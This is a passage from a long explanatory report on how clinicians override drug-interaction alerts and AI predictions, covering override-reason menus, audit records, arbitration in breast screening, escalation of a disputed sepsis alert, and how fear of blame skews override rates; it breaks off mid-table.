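The most common reason in Slight and colleagues' sample was "will monitor as recommended", which clinicians chose for 218 of the 496 overrides (43.9%). The researchers counted clinicians as having followed through if they ordered the relevant test in time, for example within three weeks for a clotting test or three days for a methotrexate level. Clinicians did so in 43 (35.5%) of the 121 "will monitor" overrides that had passed the first screening. Those who said they would adjust a dose followed through more often, in 21 of 35 cases (60%).

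Clinicians carried out the promised action in 214 of the 338 overrides that passed the screening. If an appropriate override requires both an acceptable reason and the promised action, the share of appropriate overrides drops from 68% to 43%. The true share among all clinicians may be higher, because the sample included only those who overrode most often. Some tests may also have taken place elsewhere or become unnecessary when the patient stopped taking one of the drugs.

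One remedy is to let clinicians order the test from the alert itself. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) found that only one of ten American sites had done this for precautions, and only for a few interactions. But the system that Slight and colleagues studied already offered follow-up tests when a clinician overrode an alert, so offering them may not be enough. A hospital could also remind the clinician if no result has arrived by the deadline.

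### Why recorded reasons are often useless

The Saudi hospitals required doctors to choose a reason from a menu each time they overrode an alert. In 37.7% of the 4.2 million overrides, they chose "no overridden reason selected", and in 43.3% they chose "physician approved override". Doctors typed text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters such as "CCCC".

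The menu gave doctors little chance to explain their overrides. Its other options included "physician clinical judgement" and "physician addressed". None described a fact about the patient, so even a conscientious doctor could not use the menu to report that the patient had taken the drug safely for years. The software also produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, which left doctors little time to type a reason.

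Longer menus can fail too. The ten sites that Wright and colleagues studied offered between 3 and 100 reasons for overriding an interaction alert. At seven sites, some options had nothing to do with interactions, often because the hospital used one menu for every kind of drug alert. Clinicians chose irrelevant reasons, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", almost 85,000 times in a year. At the site with 100 options, where giving a reason was voluntary, clinicians gave one for only 12% of overrides.

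Some of the more sensible reasons created risks. For example, clinicians could choose "defer to pharmacist", but the software did not necessarily notify the pharmacist. The clinician might then believe that someone else was checking the prescription when nobody was.

A clinician who gives no reason for an override may still have had one. In Slight and colleagues' sample, clinicians chose "other" without explanation in 80 cases, and the reviewer found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of them. A hospital that treated every blank as carelessness would therefore misjudge many of its staff, although a reviewer may also find a reason in the notes that the clinician never considered.

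Override reasons are more useful when the options fit the decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a rule-based alert that recommended blood-pressure treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert appeared when a primary care doctor opened the patient's chart. The doctor had to accept it, override it with a reason, or postpone it to the next visit, which required no reason. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%) and postponed 182 (14.6%).

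In 650 of the 742 overrides, doctors said they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are steps a doctor would normally take before prescribing, not objections to the advice. They suggest, as does one doctor's comment, "Never met him yet," that the alert came too early in the visit.

In the 98 free-text comments, some doctors disagreed with the alert ("Does not have CKD", meaning chronic kidney disease), and others reported that the patient had reacted badly to the recommended drug. Several passed responsibility to someone else, with comments such as "Not PCP" (not the patient's primary care physician).

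Doctors often closed the alert and then placed the recommended order elsewhere in the record, so many of these overrides were not rejections of the advice. In the randomised trial of this alert, 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw it received an order that matched its recommendations, compared with 34.6% of patients whose doctors did not see it.

Acceptances could be misleading too. Doctors later signed only about a third of the orders they placed through the alert. In four cases, a doctor seems to have signed a drug order by mistake, and one patient wrote to ask about a medicine they had never taken.

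### Overriding an AI prediction

A rule-based alert gives the clinician a specific claim to dispute. If it warns that potassium is low, a doctor can reply that the latest result was normal, and a reviewer can check that result. An AI that reports only a high risk of sepsis gives the doctor no rule to dispute. The doctor may answer that the patient looks well, but this doesn't identify what the AI got wrong.

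Reviewers of such an AI therefore have no direct equivalent to the Saudi pharmacists' question of whether the alert followed its rule. They can check whether the software received the right image and up-to-date measurements, and how often similar outputs have proved correct. The clinician's reason should describe the patient, since clinicians usually cannot tell how the AI reached its answer.

Many overrides of drug alerts are harmless, but hospitals should not assume that most overrides of an AI are harmless too. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, about two-thirds of clinicians' overrides were wrong. The more accurate the tool, the more likely an override is to be a mistake, unless clinicians are good at spotting its errors.

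There is much less evidence about the reasons clinicians give for rejecting AI predictions. *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (Mazor, Farhat and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few large tests in practice. The AI read imaging reports at an American cancer centre to find patients whose cancer was progressing and who were likely to need new treatment. It then triggered emails to their doctors listing clinical trials that might suit the patients. Each email included a question about whether it was reasonable to consider new treatment.

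The doctors answered only 254 of 2,136 emails (11.9%), and in 44 of those answers they disagreed with the AI. When the researchers read those 44 patients' records, they found only one clear false positive. In 27 cases, the cancer was progressing slowly, or the scans were equivocal or showed a mixed response. Three patients seemed too ill for new treatment, and five disagreements had no obvious explanation. Most of the disagreements were about whether the change on the scan called for action yet, and a menu offering only "AI wrong" would not have recorded that.

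The low response rate makes it hard to say how often the centre's doctors disagreed with the AI overall. The survey question was also easier to agree with than the AI's prediction that treatment would change within 30 days. Doctors agreed or had already changed treatment in 83% of their answers, but only 35% of all the imaging reports that the AI flagged for new treatment led to a new treatment plan within 30 days.

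Sepsis predictions have a similar problem with missing responses. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that in 2023, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from a widely used sepsis model made by Epic, an electronic health record company. Staff may never have read the other 87%, so those alerts were not necessarily overridden.

Some hospitals let staff mute repeated alerts, which can hide useful ones. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) simulated muting with the second version of Epic's sepsis model. With muting, the model's ability to separate patients with and without sepsis fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Patients who developed sepsis had often triggered an early false alarm, and muting after that alarm suppressed later, more useful ones. Override logs should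 include muted alerts, because a reviewer who can't see them may conclude that the AI gave no warning.

### What an override record should contain

Singh and colleagues propose recording the patient's condition, the AI's recommendation, the clinician's response and identity, the action taken, the hospital's payment arrangements and the later outcome. They work for a company that develops such systems and have not yet published a test of their framework. Most of these fields would still help any reviewer, and a hospital should also record the software version and the clinician's first judgement.

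The table shows a possible record for the endocrinologist who overrides the AI's flag on an 18 mm thyroid nodule.

| Field | Example entry | Use in a review |
|---|---|---|
| Output shown | "Highly suspicious", with the analysed image, time and software version | Reconstructs what the endocrinologist saw |
| First judgement | Benign cyst, entered before the flag appeared | Shows whether the flag changed their mind |
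| Response | Override, rather than partial acceptance or postponement | Keeps delays and partial agreement out of the override rate |
| Reason | Clearer second image shows a thin, smooth wall around clear fluid | Gives a fact that another doctor can check |
| Action taken | No biopsy, repeat scan ordered | Shows whether the endocrinologist kept a promise to follow up |
| Later outcome | Repeat scan unchanged after a year | Helps to judge the AI and the decision |

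The software can fill in most of these fields automatically, including actions the clinician takes outside the alert, so the clinician has to enter only the first judgement, the response and the reason.

Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons clinicians override AI recommendations. The clinician may know something the AI does not, such as that the patient has stopped taking a medicine (context), or may have the same information but disagree (judgement). They may agree but lack time (workflow) or have to follow a local rule (protocol). They may also lack the skill or confidence to act on the advice (capability). For example, a nurse practitioner who has never started anyone on the recommended heart-failure drug might refer the patient to a cardiologist.

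These categories are useful for analysis but would make a poor menu of reasons for clinicians to choose from. Few clinicians will record that they do not know how to carry out a recommendation, particularly if a lawyer might later read it. Singh and colleagues expect to infer the category from patterns of overrides. A practical menu might offer "wrong about this patient", "already known or treated", "right, but action unsuitable", "someone else's decision" and "will decide later", with space for one fact about the patient. Choosing "someone else's decision" should send a message to the person responsible for it.

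### Whether to ask for reasons for agreement too

If clinicians must explain overrides but not acceptances, accepting is less work. In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) argues that following the AI can then seem safer than using one's own judgement, especially where managers track overrides. A record of override reasons alone would also omit clinicians who accept wrong advice. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them, so those acceptances provide almost no evidence of whether the recommendations are good.

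The objection to recording a reason for every decision is the extra work. Modi notes that clinicians in intensive care may face dozens of alerts per shift, many of which already require documentation. Suppose clinicians override 100 of the 1,000 outputs an AI produces in a month. If each reason takes 15 seconds to record, explaining only the overrides takes 25 minutes a month, while explaining every decision takes over four hours. Many of the extra entries would probably be worthless, judging by what busy doctors typed in Riyadh, and clinicians can copy a reason for agreeing from the AI's own explanation.

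A better compromise is to require a reason for a random tenth of all decisions, whether the clinician accepted or overrode the output. In this example, that would still mean 100 requests a month, but overriding would take no more work than accepting. The hospital would get only about ten required override reasons a month, so it should also let clinicians comment voluntarily on any output, which can be enough to expose serious faults.

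### When overrides cluster

In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) used override comments to look for faulty alerts at the Boston hospital group that Slight and colleagues had studied. Of the 282 rules that had triggered alerts, 120 had at least ten override comments. They read a sample of comments for each of these 120 and checked them against patients' records. They found that 62 rules were broken, meaning that at least one alert had contradicted the rule's stated logic. Another 13 did not account for important information in the chart.

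One alert was supposed to warn when a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium result. Doctors complained that it appeared for patients with normal results. This happened because the laboratory sometimes entered a word, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample, instead of the number the software required. After the hospital group corrected the rule, the alert appeared 474 times a week instead of 977. Another alert recommended a beta blocker for patients who were already taking one, because the software had classified their drug separately.

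The content of the comments was more useful than their number for finding faulty rules. When the researchers ranked rules by how often clinicians commented on them, 8 of the top 20 were faulty, fewer than the 12 or so expected from a random order. When they ranked rules by the share of comments with signs of frustration, such as angry words or repeated exclamation marks, 16 of the top 20 were faulty. The hospital group now sends all new comments to its alert team every day. Hospitals with too many comments to read might use a language model to summarise them, an approach that *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) evaluated at Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

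A sudden rise in overrides can also reveal a problem outside the software. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system, and found that 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One of the 11 warned that a patient was not under the right infection precautions. Overrides of that alert rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site.

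The technical team found no error in the alert's logic, so reviewing only the software would not have explained the rise. It came around the time the Mayo Clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and the alert was going to bedside nurses who regarded checking isolation as the infection-control team's job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert to that team instead.

A hospital can look for clusters of overrides by software version, scanner, clinic and type of patient. Suppose endocrinologists normally override 10% of an AI's thyroid flags, but override 10 of 40 on images from a new ultrasound machine. If the true rate were still 10%, a result at least this high would occur about once in 200 such groups. That is a good reason to inspect the images, but a hospital that checks 200 groups should expect about one such cluster by chance. The case for a fault is stronger if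 several endocrinologists independently describe the same error. If all ten overrides come from one person, the hospital should look at that person's decisions first.

Overrides may also cluster around good advice. Singh and colleagues imagine that 35 of 50 primary care clinicians override a recommendation to start a heart-failure drug because they are unsure how to manage it. An AI that learned from these overrides would wrongly stop recommending the drug. Clinicians could then no longer accept or override the advice, so the mistake would never show up in the override data. Before removing a recommendation that clinicians often override, a hospital should compare it with clinical guidelines and ask whether staff need training.

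Overrides also cannot reveal warnings that never appeared. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that it is particularly difficult to detect when an alert fails to appear. If an AI stops flagging a certain kind of thyroid cancer, endocrinologists have no flag to override. To find such failures, a hospital has to start with patients later diagnosed with cancer and check what the AI reported about their earlier scans.

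## Who decides when clinician and AI disagree

When a clinician overrides an AI, any review of the override record usually happens after the patient has been treated or sent home. Escalation passes the disagreement to another person or body while the decision is still open. Breast-screening programmes have long done this through arbitration, in which a further reader or a panel settles the case when two readers of a mammogram disagree.

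The same procedure for resolving disagreements is unlikely to suit both urgent and non-urgent decisions. An endocrinologist who sees a benign cyst where the AI flags an 18 mm nodule has days or weeks to ask a colleague, while an emergency department nurse who thinks an alert is about to cause harm has minutes.

### Five designs

The table gives a workable form of each design. The time limits and interim steps are suggestions.

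| Design | Trigger | Who decides | What they see | Time limit | Until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating clinician alone | Any disagreement | Treating clinician | Patient and AI output | Set by the patient's condition | Clinician's own plan |
| Second human consulted | AI contradicts the clinician's diagnosis | Treating clinician, after hearing a colleague's reasons | The same evidence, then both opinions | Minutes on a ward, days in a clinic | Steps that both plans share |
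| Panel arbitrates | Two readings differ | Two or three readers, by consensus | Current and earlier images, then both opinions | Before the result goes out | Patient waits for the result |
| One direction only | AI flags a case that humans cleared | Senior readers | Images with the AI's marks | Before the result goes out | Patient waits for the result |
| Case also goes to those who run the tool | Repeated errors, or one dangerous error | Clinicians decide on the patient, the tool's team on the software | Logged input, output and outcome | Same day if dangerous | Care continues, and the team may restrict the tool |

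Leaving the decision to the treating clinician is quick, and everyone knows who is responsible, but the patient then depends entirely on that clinician's ability to tell a right output from a wrong one. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, point out that the European Union's AI Act and World Health Organization guidance both require that people be able to overrule an AI, but neither makes clear when they should.

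Any design that involves more people needs a narrow trigger, or it will use up their time on trivial differences. A sensible rule is to involve them only when the two opinions would lead to different actions. A disagreement over an 8 mm thyroid nodule, too small for a biopsy on either reading, would not need another reviewer.

A programme can save work by escalating only one kind of disagreement. If it reviews only the cases that the AI flagged and its staff did not, it will find some cancers the staff missed but also recall more healthy women. Reviewing only the cases that staff flagged and the AI did not will reduce false alarms, but the programme will then ignore anything only the AI found.

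### Whether a disagreement calls for a second doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that a doctor who disagrees with an AI should not settle the conflict alone. They first consider two doctors who disagree. Both are experts with the same evidence, so each should give the other's view equal weight and become less sure of their own. The treating doctor is responsible for the final diagnosis and can't dismiss a colleague's view without justification. The two doctors resolve their disagreement by exchanging reasons.

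Kempt and Nagel think that a doctor cannot settle a disagreement with an AI by discussing reasons, because the AI's output comes from statistical associations rather than reasons. They think techniques for interpreting AI don't solve this problem, because the doctor still has to supply the reasons when interpreting the result. So the doctor must either accept a diagnosis they cannot confirm or reject one without being able to say why it is wrong.

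One proposed solution is the "rule of disagreement". If the AI contradicts the treating doctor's initial diagnosis, another doctor must give an opinion. If the AI confirms the diagnosis, nobody needs to do anything more.

Kempt and Nagel reject the objection that a sufficiently accurate AI should prevail even if it can't explain its recommendation. They argue that choosing the side with the better record selects a diagnosis without resolving the disagreement, and leaves nobody who can answer for a mistake. They compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. The treating doctor could not simply adopt that diagnosis.

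This is a good argument about responsibility, but it doesn't show that patients would do better under the rule. If the AI is right more often than either doctor, two doctors who overrule it may only share the blame for a mistake. The claim that an AI cannot respond to reasons is also out of date, because language models respond to a doctor's objections. In Everett and colleagues' trial, however, the model's analysis leaned towards whatever diagnosis the doctor had pasted in.

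The rule works only if the doctor makes a diagnosis first. In a shorter piece, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel worry that doctors will fit their own diagnosis to the AI's. They suggest appealing to professional ethics and using software that responds only after the doctor has committed to an answer. Even then, a busy doctor has a reason to defer to the AI, because disagreeing with it means finding a colleague.

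It is also unclear who has the final say. In the shorter piece, the second doctor breaks the tie, while in the full article, the doctor in charge makes the final diagnosis. A hospital that adopted the rule would have to decide what happens when the second doctor sides with the AI and the first still disagrees.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justification too. Two doctors can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, so they have to compare reasons before treating their agreement as support. If nobody can inspect the AI's reasons, a doctor will find it as hard to justify counting its agreement as confirmation as to justify dismissing its disagreement. The rule requiring another opinion would then apply to every case, and diagnosis would take longer than it did without AI. Jongsma and Sand consider this a possible reason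 to reject the rule altogether. They would rather make AI easier to interpret and train doctors to notice when a tool's accuracy declines or its input data are poor.

A doctor and an AI can agree and both be wrong. Still, agreements don't necessarily all need the same check as disagreements, because errors may be far more common in one group than in the other.

### Ten thousand mammograms

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer. A human reader detects 80% of the cancers (sensitivity) and correctly clears 96% of the women without cancer (specificity). The AI has 85% sensitivity and 94% specificity. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is just as likely to catch a cancer the reader missed as any other.

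The AI alone then flags 80 × 0.20 × 0.85 = 13.6 women with cancer and 9,920 × 0.96 × 0.06 = 571.4 women without it. The same method gives the sizes of the other groups.

| | Women | With cancer | Without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 78 | 54 | 24 |
| AI alone flags | 585 | 14 | 571 |
| Reader alone flags | 383 | 10 | 373 |
| Neither flags | 8,954 | 2 | 8,952 |

The disagreement rule would send 968 women's mammograms to another reader, and extending it to agreements would send all 10,000. The 78 mammograms that both the clinician and the AI flagged are worth another reading, since almost a third are false alarms. But only about one in 3,700 of the 8,954 women whom both cleared has cancer. Reviewing a random 5% of them would take about 450 readings and would usually find no cancer. The programme would learn more about the cases both cleared by tracing the women who are later diagnosed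 with cancer.

The value of reviewing the 968 disagreements depends on what the arbitrators do with them.

| How disagreements are settled | Cases reviewed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the reader | 968 | 461 | 64 |
| Always side with the AI | 968 | 663 | 68 |
| Recall every woman whom either flags | 0 | 1,046 | 78 |
| Arbitrators uphold 70% of correct flags and 15% of wrong ones | 968 | 236 | 71 |
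| The same arbitrators review only the AI's lone flags | 585 | 556 | 74 |

Arbitrators who always side with the human reader recall exactly the women the reader would have recalled without AI. The programme pays for an AI and 968 reviews but still misses the 14 cancers that only the AI flagged. Yet these arbitrators would look good if the programme counted only how often they were right to overrule the AI, because 571 of the 585 cases that only the AI flagged (98%) are false alarms. A programme therefore has to count both the correct and the false AI flags that its arbitrators overrule.

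The arbitrators in the last two rows do better because they can partly tell correct flags from wrong ones. Reviewing only the cases that the AI alone flagged finds about three more cancers than reviewing all disagreements, because the arbitrators cannot dismiss the reader's correct flags. But it also means recalling 320 more women.

Assuming independent errors can make the AI look more useful than it is, because cancers that are hard for people to see may also be hard for the AI. If the AI caught only half of the 16 cancers the reader missed, while still catching 85% overall, the AI alone would flag eight cancers and both would miss the other eight. Arbitration could then recover fewer missed cancers, and more errors would occur in cases where the reader and the AI agreed.

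### What arbitrators did with correct AI flags

Four studies published in 2026 tested different ways of settling disagreements in breast screening.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with Google's AI for 45,602 women who had already been screened at two English centres. Pairs drawn from 22 readers arbitrated disagreements. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), 10,889 women in Scotland had the usual two human readings. Two or three senior readers then reviewed any case that the AI had flagged but routine reading had cleared.

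*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) added AI to the two human readings for 15,356 women in Germany. Both readers and a programme director then met to discuss every case that either reader or the AI had flagged. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* used a test set of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The second reader saw the first reader's marks and decided alone, without arbitration.

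| Study | Who settled the case | Flags overruled | Correct AI flags overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Pair of readers | 2,307 of 3,124 wrong AI flags | 93 |
| de Vries and colleagues | Two or three senior readers | 1,290 of 1,345 lone AI flags | Unknown without longer follow-up |
| Lehnen and colleagues | Two readers and a programme director | 712 of 861 lone AI flags | Unknown without longer follow-up |
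| *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched cohort* | Second reader alone | 193 of 394 wrong flags, from AI and human first readers together | 13 |

Only Warren and colleagues followed women for long enough to count the correct flags that arbitrators overruled in ordinary screening. They counted 93, of which 13 were for cancers that the original screening had found, 28 for interval cancers (those that appear between screening rounds), and 52 for cancers found at the next round three years later.

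Arbitrators overruled only about 4% of the AI's roughly 332 flags on cancers found at the original screening. But they overruled 80 of its roughly 105 flags (76%) on women with interval or next-round cancers, and 74% of its wrong flags. So for the cancers that AI might have helped diagnose earlier, arbitrators were no more likely to accept a correct flag than a wrong one.

Before arbitration, the human reader, the AI or both had flagged about a third of these later cancers, while pairs of human readers had flagged about a seventh. After arbitration, the shares fell to 8% and 6%. Replacing one reader with AI was about as accurate overall as using two humans, but arbitration removed most of the potential for earlier diagnosis.

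In some of the overruled cases, the AI had flagged a woman who had cancer or later developed it, but had marked the wrong place. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 cases, and the AI's marks missed it in 36 of those. An arbitrator who rejected such a mark had judged it correctly. In the other 48, the AI had correctly marked at least one cancer, although often with other, mistaken marks nearby.

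The arbitrators also looked at the woman's earlier mammograms, where available, while the AI analysed only the current ones. Three-quarters of the cancers where they overruled the AI had earlier images, and in about two-thirds of those cases the readers said the earlier images had affected their decision. An area that has not changed in three years is usually less worrying, but some slow-growing cancers will also look unchanged.

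Overruling the AI also spared about 25 women a needless recall for every correct flag overruled. The arbitrators do not seem careless, given that 8,148 of the 8,732 cases they read, with and without AI, involved no cancer.

The Scottish and German panels found similar numbers of cancers among women flagged only by the AI, though the German panel recalled a much larger share of them. The Scottish panel recalled 55 of 1,345 women (4%) and found 11 cancers, while the German panel recalled 149 of 861 (17%) and found 10. This could mean the Scottish panel missed few cancers, but the programmes used different AI tools and patients, and nobody yet knows how many of the women either panel cleared had cancer. Lehnen and colleagues list a sensitivity of 100% for two readers plus AI, but only because they counted no cancers beyond those the readers and the AI had found.

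In the Scottish study, the panel spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of its reviews. Three of the 11 cancers came from these quick reviews, so a short review was not always careless. Readers without access to the AI output had already cleared four of the 11 in routine arbitration, so the AI's mark or the second discussion made a difference in at least those four cases.

There is some evidence that panels discount a flag because it comes from AI. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports results from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of 54,991 women. The consensus panel recalled 14.2% of women flagged only by a single radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI. Of the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged by the radiologist and 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer. Recalls therefore found about ten cancers per 1,000 AI flags and five per 1,000 radiologist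 flags. The panel seems to have demanded stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag. Interval cancers had not yet been analysed, so it was unclear whether the panel had overruled many correct AI flags.

In the study of second readers, participants corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they were told whether the first reader was an AI or a human, and 13.6% when they weren't. They dismissed 13 correct flags, all from the AI, seven when they were told the source and six when they weren't. Telling readers the source therefore seems to have helped them catch errors without making them dismiss many more correct flags, but 13 cases are too few to be sure. Readers also couldn't see earlier mammograms, and cancer was far more common than in ordinary screening, so the rates would probably differ in a clinic.

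A programme could get some of both benefits by showing arbitrators all marks in the same style, asking for a provisional verdict, and then revealing which marks came from the AI. It should also compare how often arbitrators recall women flagged by humans and women flagged by the AI, and how many of the recalled women in each group have cancer.

De Vries and colleagues also used the Scottish data to simulate a programme in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman did not need to return. At one setting, this cut the human workload by 37% and still detected all 106 cancers found by routine reading. This supports, at least for screening, Kempt and Nagel's view that a decision can stand without a further check when the clinician and AI agree. But first readers might become less careful if they knew that only an AI would check their work, and the simulation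 could not count cancers that everyone missed.

### How much work arbitration adds

In the invented example, two human readers with the same accuracy and independent errors would disagree about 788 women. Replacing one reader with the AI raises that number to 968 but saves 10,000 human readings.

Warren and colleagues found that the increase in arbitration depends on local rules. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and its arbitration caseload rose by 142%, from 3.9% to 9.4% of women. The other already arbitrated every recall, including those on which both readers agreed, and its caseload rose by 22%. They estimated that total reading time would still fall by 36% and 44%, assuming that an arbitration takes as long as five single readings, but on that assumption the published counts give a saving of about a third at each centre. The AI could not process 8.7% of the women's images, which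 would still need two human readers.

The size of the arbitration panel also affects how much human reading is saved. The Scottish study's main design simulated the replacement of second readers and added an extra review of cases that only the AI had flagged. Human readings would fall by 31% with one arbitrator per extra review, but by only 19% with three. A larger panel may therefore use up much of the reading work that a programme short of radiologists hoped to save.

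### When the tool itself needs attention

Arbitrators can correct an AI's error in one woman's case, but they cannot stop the AI from repeating it. The people who run the tool can change its threshold, restrict its use or ask the manufacturer for a correction. They need to see disagreements in both directions, including cancers that staff found and the AI missed.

Lehnen and colleagues used such cases to look for a better threshold. The AI had missed 13 of the 115 cancers, and many of those it missed had scores just below the cutoff. It had also referred many women to the conference only because of specks of calcium with relatively low scores, and none of these women had cancer. Dropping those flags and adding certain near-misses would have raised the number of cancers the AI flagged from 102 to 107, but also raised its referrals from 1,223 to 1,759. The researchers devised the new rule after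 seeing the results, so it needs testing on other women.

In the Scottish study, the AI flagged 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in earlier work at the same site. The manufacturer had recommended recalibrating the AI before the study, but the researchers lacked the time and approvals. A change in the mammography machine's software may have contributed to the rise. An individual arbitrator could not have discovered this from the cases they reviewed.

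Bedside staff can have similar complaints. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a wearable monitor at UC Davis Health that sent nurses vague alerts about changes in vital signs. Before the hospital introduced it, nurses asked how quickly they would have to respond, and a union representative recalled getting few clear answers. The hospital dropped the device after a pilot of about a year, saying that its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. An escalation path for individual patients would not have resolved the nurses' objection, which was to the tool as a whole.

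### A sepsis alert in Nevada

Scientific American also recounts a disagreement at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to take the patient to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

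Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were not working properly. He warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The account appears to rest largely on Hart's recollection. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said its AI tools support staff judgement and do not replace it. The article does not establish whether the woman had sepsis or what the fluids would have done to her.

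The alert may have been right. Hart objected to the treatment, not the suspicion of sepsis, and the standard treatment can harm a patient who does have sepsis. Kempt and Nagel's rule would not have helped, because it applies when an AI contradicts a doctor's diagnosis. No doctor had made a diagnosis yet, and the two nurses disagreed about what the alert required. A ward needs a rule that covers disagreements about the proposed action as well as the diagnosis.

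The decision reached a doctor only because one happened to be within earshot. If the doctor had been in another room, Hart would have had to keep refusing, give in, or leave the patient and go find help.

### When minutes count and the objector is junior

Screening arbitrators usually choose between recalling a woman and not recalling her, and she needs no treatment while they decide. On a ward, doctors may have several plans to choose from, and the patient may need treatment before they agree. Pozzi and colleagues illustrate this with an invented patient who has a small blood clot in the lung and a high risk of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers close monitoring. A second doctor might propose a third treatment, and the discussion could delay care that works only if it starts promptly. The first doctor might do better to reconsider and compromise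 on a short course of blood thinners.

This objection is strong against an open-ended consultation but weaker against one with a deadline, because a hospital can decide in advance how long staff may wait and what they should do if nobody answers.

The path also has to work for staff with little authority. Hart had years of experience at the hospital, but the charge nurse was in command. A newly qualified nurse might have given the fluids, especially if refusing could lead to punishment. Anyone caring for the patient should be able to trigger a review by naming the disputed step and a fact about the patient, such as "no fluid yet, she is on dialysis". They should not have to prove that the AI is wrong.

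The call should go straight to a named doctor on duty, not through the person who gave the order. If there is time, the doctor should examine the patient and hear the objection before looking at the alert. If the doctor doesn't answer within a few minutes, the call should pass automatically to another doctor or an emergency team.

Meanwhile, staff should carry on with everything nobody disputes. In Hart's case, only the fluids had to wait, so staff could have taken the woman to a room, checked her vital signs and prepared both treatments.

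Whether to pause the disputed step depends on how likely the objection is to be right and on the harm from each kind of mistake. Pausing is the better choice when

chance the objection is right × harm of the disputed step > chance it is wrong × harm of the delay.

Suppose objections like Hart's are right 30% of the time, and wrongly giving the fluids does five times as much harm as a five-minute delay. The expected harm is then 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 from giving the fluids immediately and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from waiting, so the team should wait, even though such objections are usually wrong. If the delay grew to half an hour and became five times as harmful, the expected harm from waiting would rise to 3.5, and the team should give the fluids immediately. Nobody can do this calculation at the bedside, so senior staff should set defaults beforehand for common alerts and for patients to whom the usual treatment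 is dangerous.

A nurse's objection should be enough to call a doctor and briefly delay a risky step, but not to decide the treatment. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, suggests a simpler rule in the same article: "if the doctor and nurse disagree, believe the nurse". He was talking about whom to consult when building AI tools. It would be a poor rule for emergencies, because nurses can be wrong too and withholding treatment from a patient with sepsis can be fatal.

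Too many escalations would also be dangerous. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false alarms. Staff had to assess every one, which took them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Calling a doctor for each doubtful alert would take doctors away from those patients too. Escalation should be reserved for cases where someone is about to give or withhold a treatment and a colleague believes that doing so will cause serious harm.

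A hospital can rehearse such a disagreement with a simulated patient and an AI alert for which the standard treatment would harm that patient. Only the most junior person in the room should know why. The exercise would show whether that person speaks up, how long a doctor takes to arrive, and whether the treatment has already started by then.

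## What clinicians risk by disagreeing with the AI

A clinician who doubts an AI output may accept it anyway if they expect blame, discipline or a lawsuit for rejecting it. Because they weighed the evidence and reached a different conclusion, their acceptance is neither deference nor informed agreement. The hospital's records will still show an ordinary acceptance, so if clinicians expect to be penalized for overriding the AI, a low override rate is weak evidence that they agree with it or defer to it.

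### How fear of blame changes the figures

In the invented set of 1,000 cases, Clinician B overrides the AI 64 times and is right in 48 of them. Suppose a colleague is sued after dismissing an AI flag, and B, who still reads cases as well as before, starts accepting the AI's recommendation in half of the cases where B would previously have overridden it.

| | B before | B afraid of blame |
|---|---|---|
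| Overrides | 64 | 32 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 75% | 75% |
| Agreement rate | 93.6% | 96.8% |
| RAIR | 90% | 95% |
| RSR | 80% | 40% |
| Right final answers | 932 | 916 |

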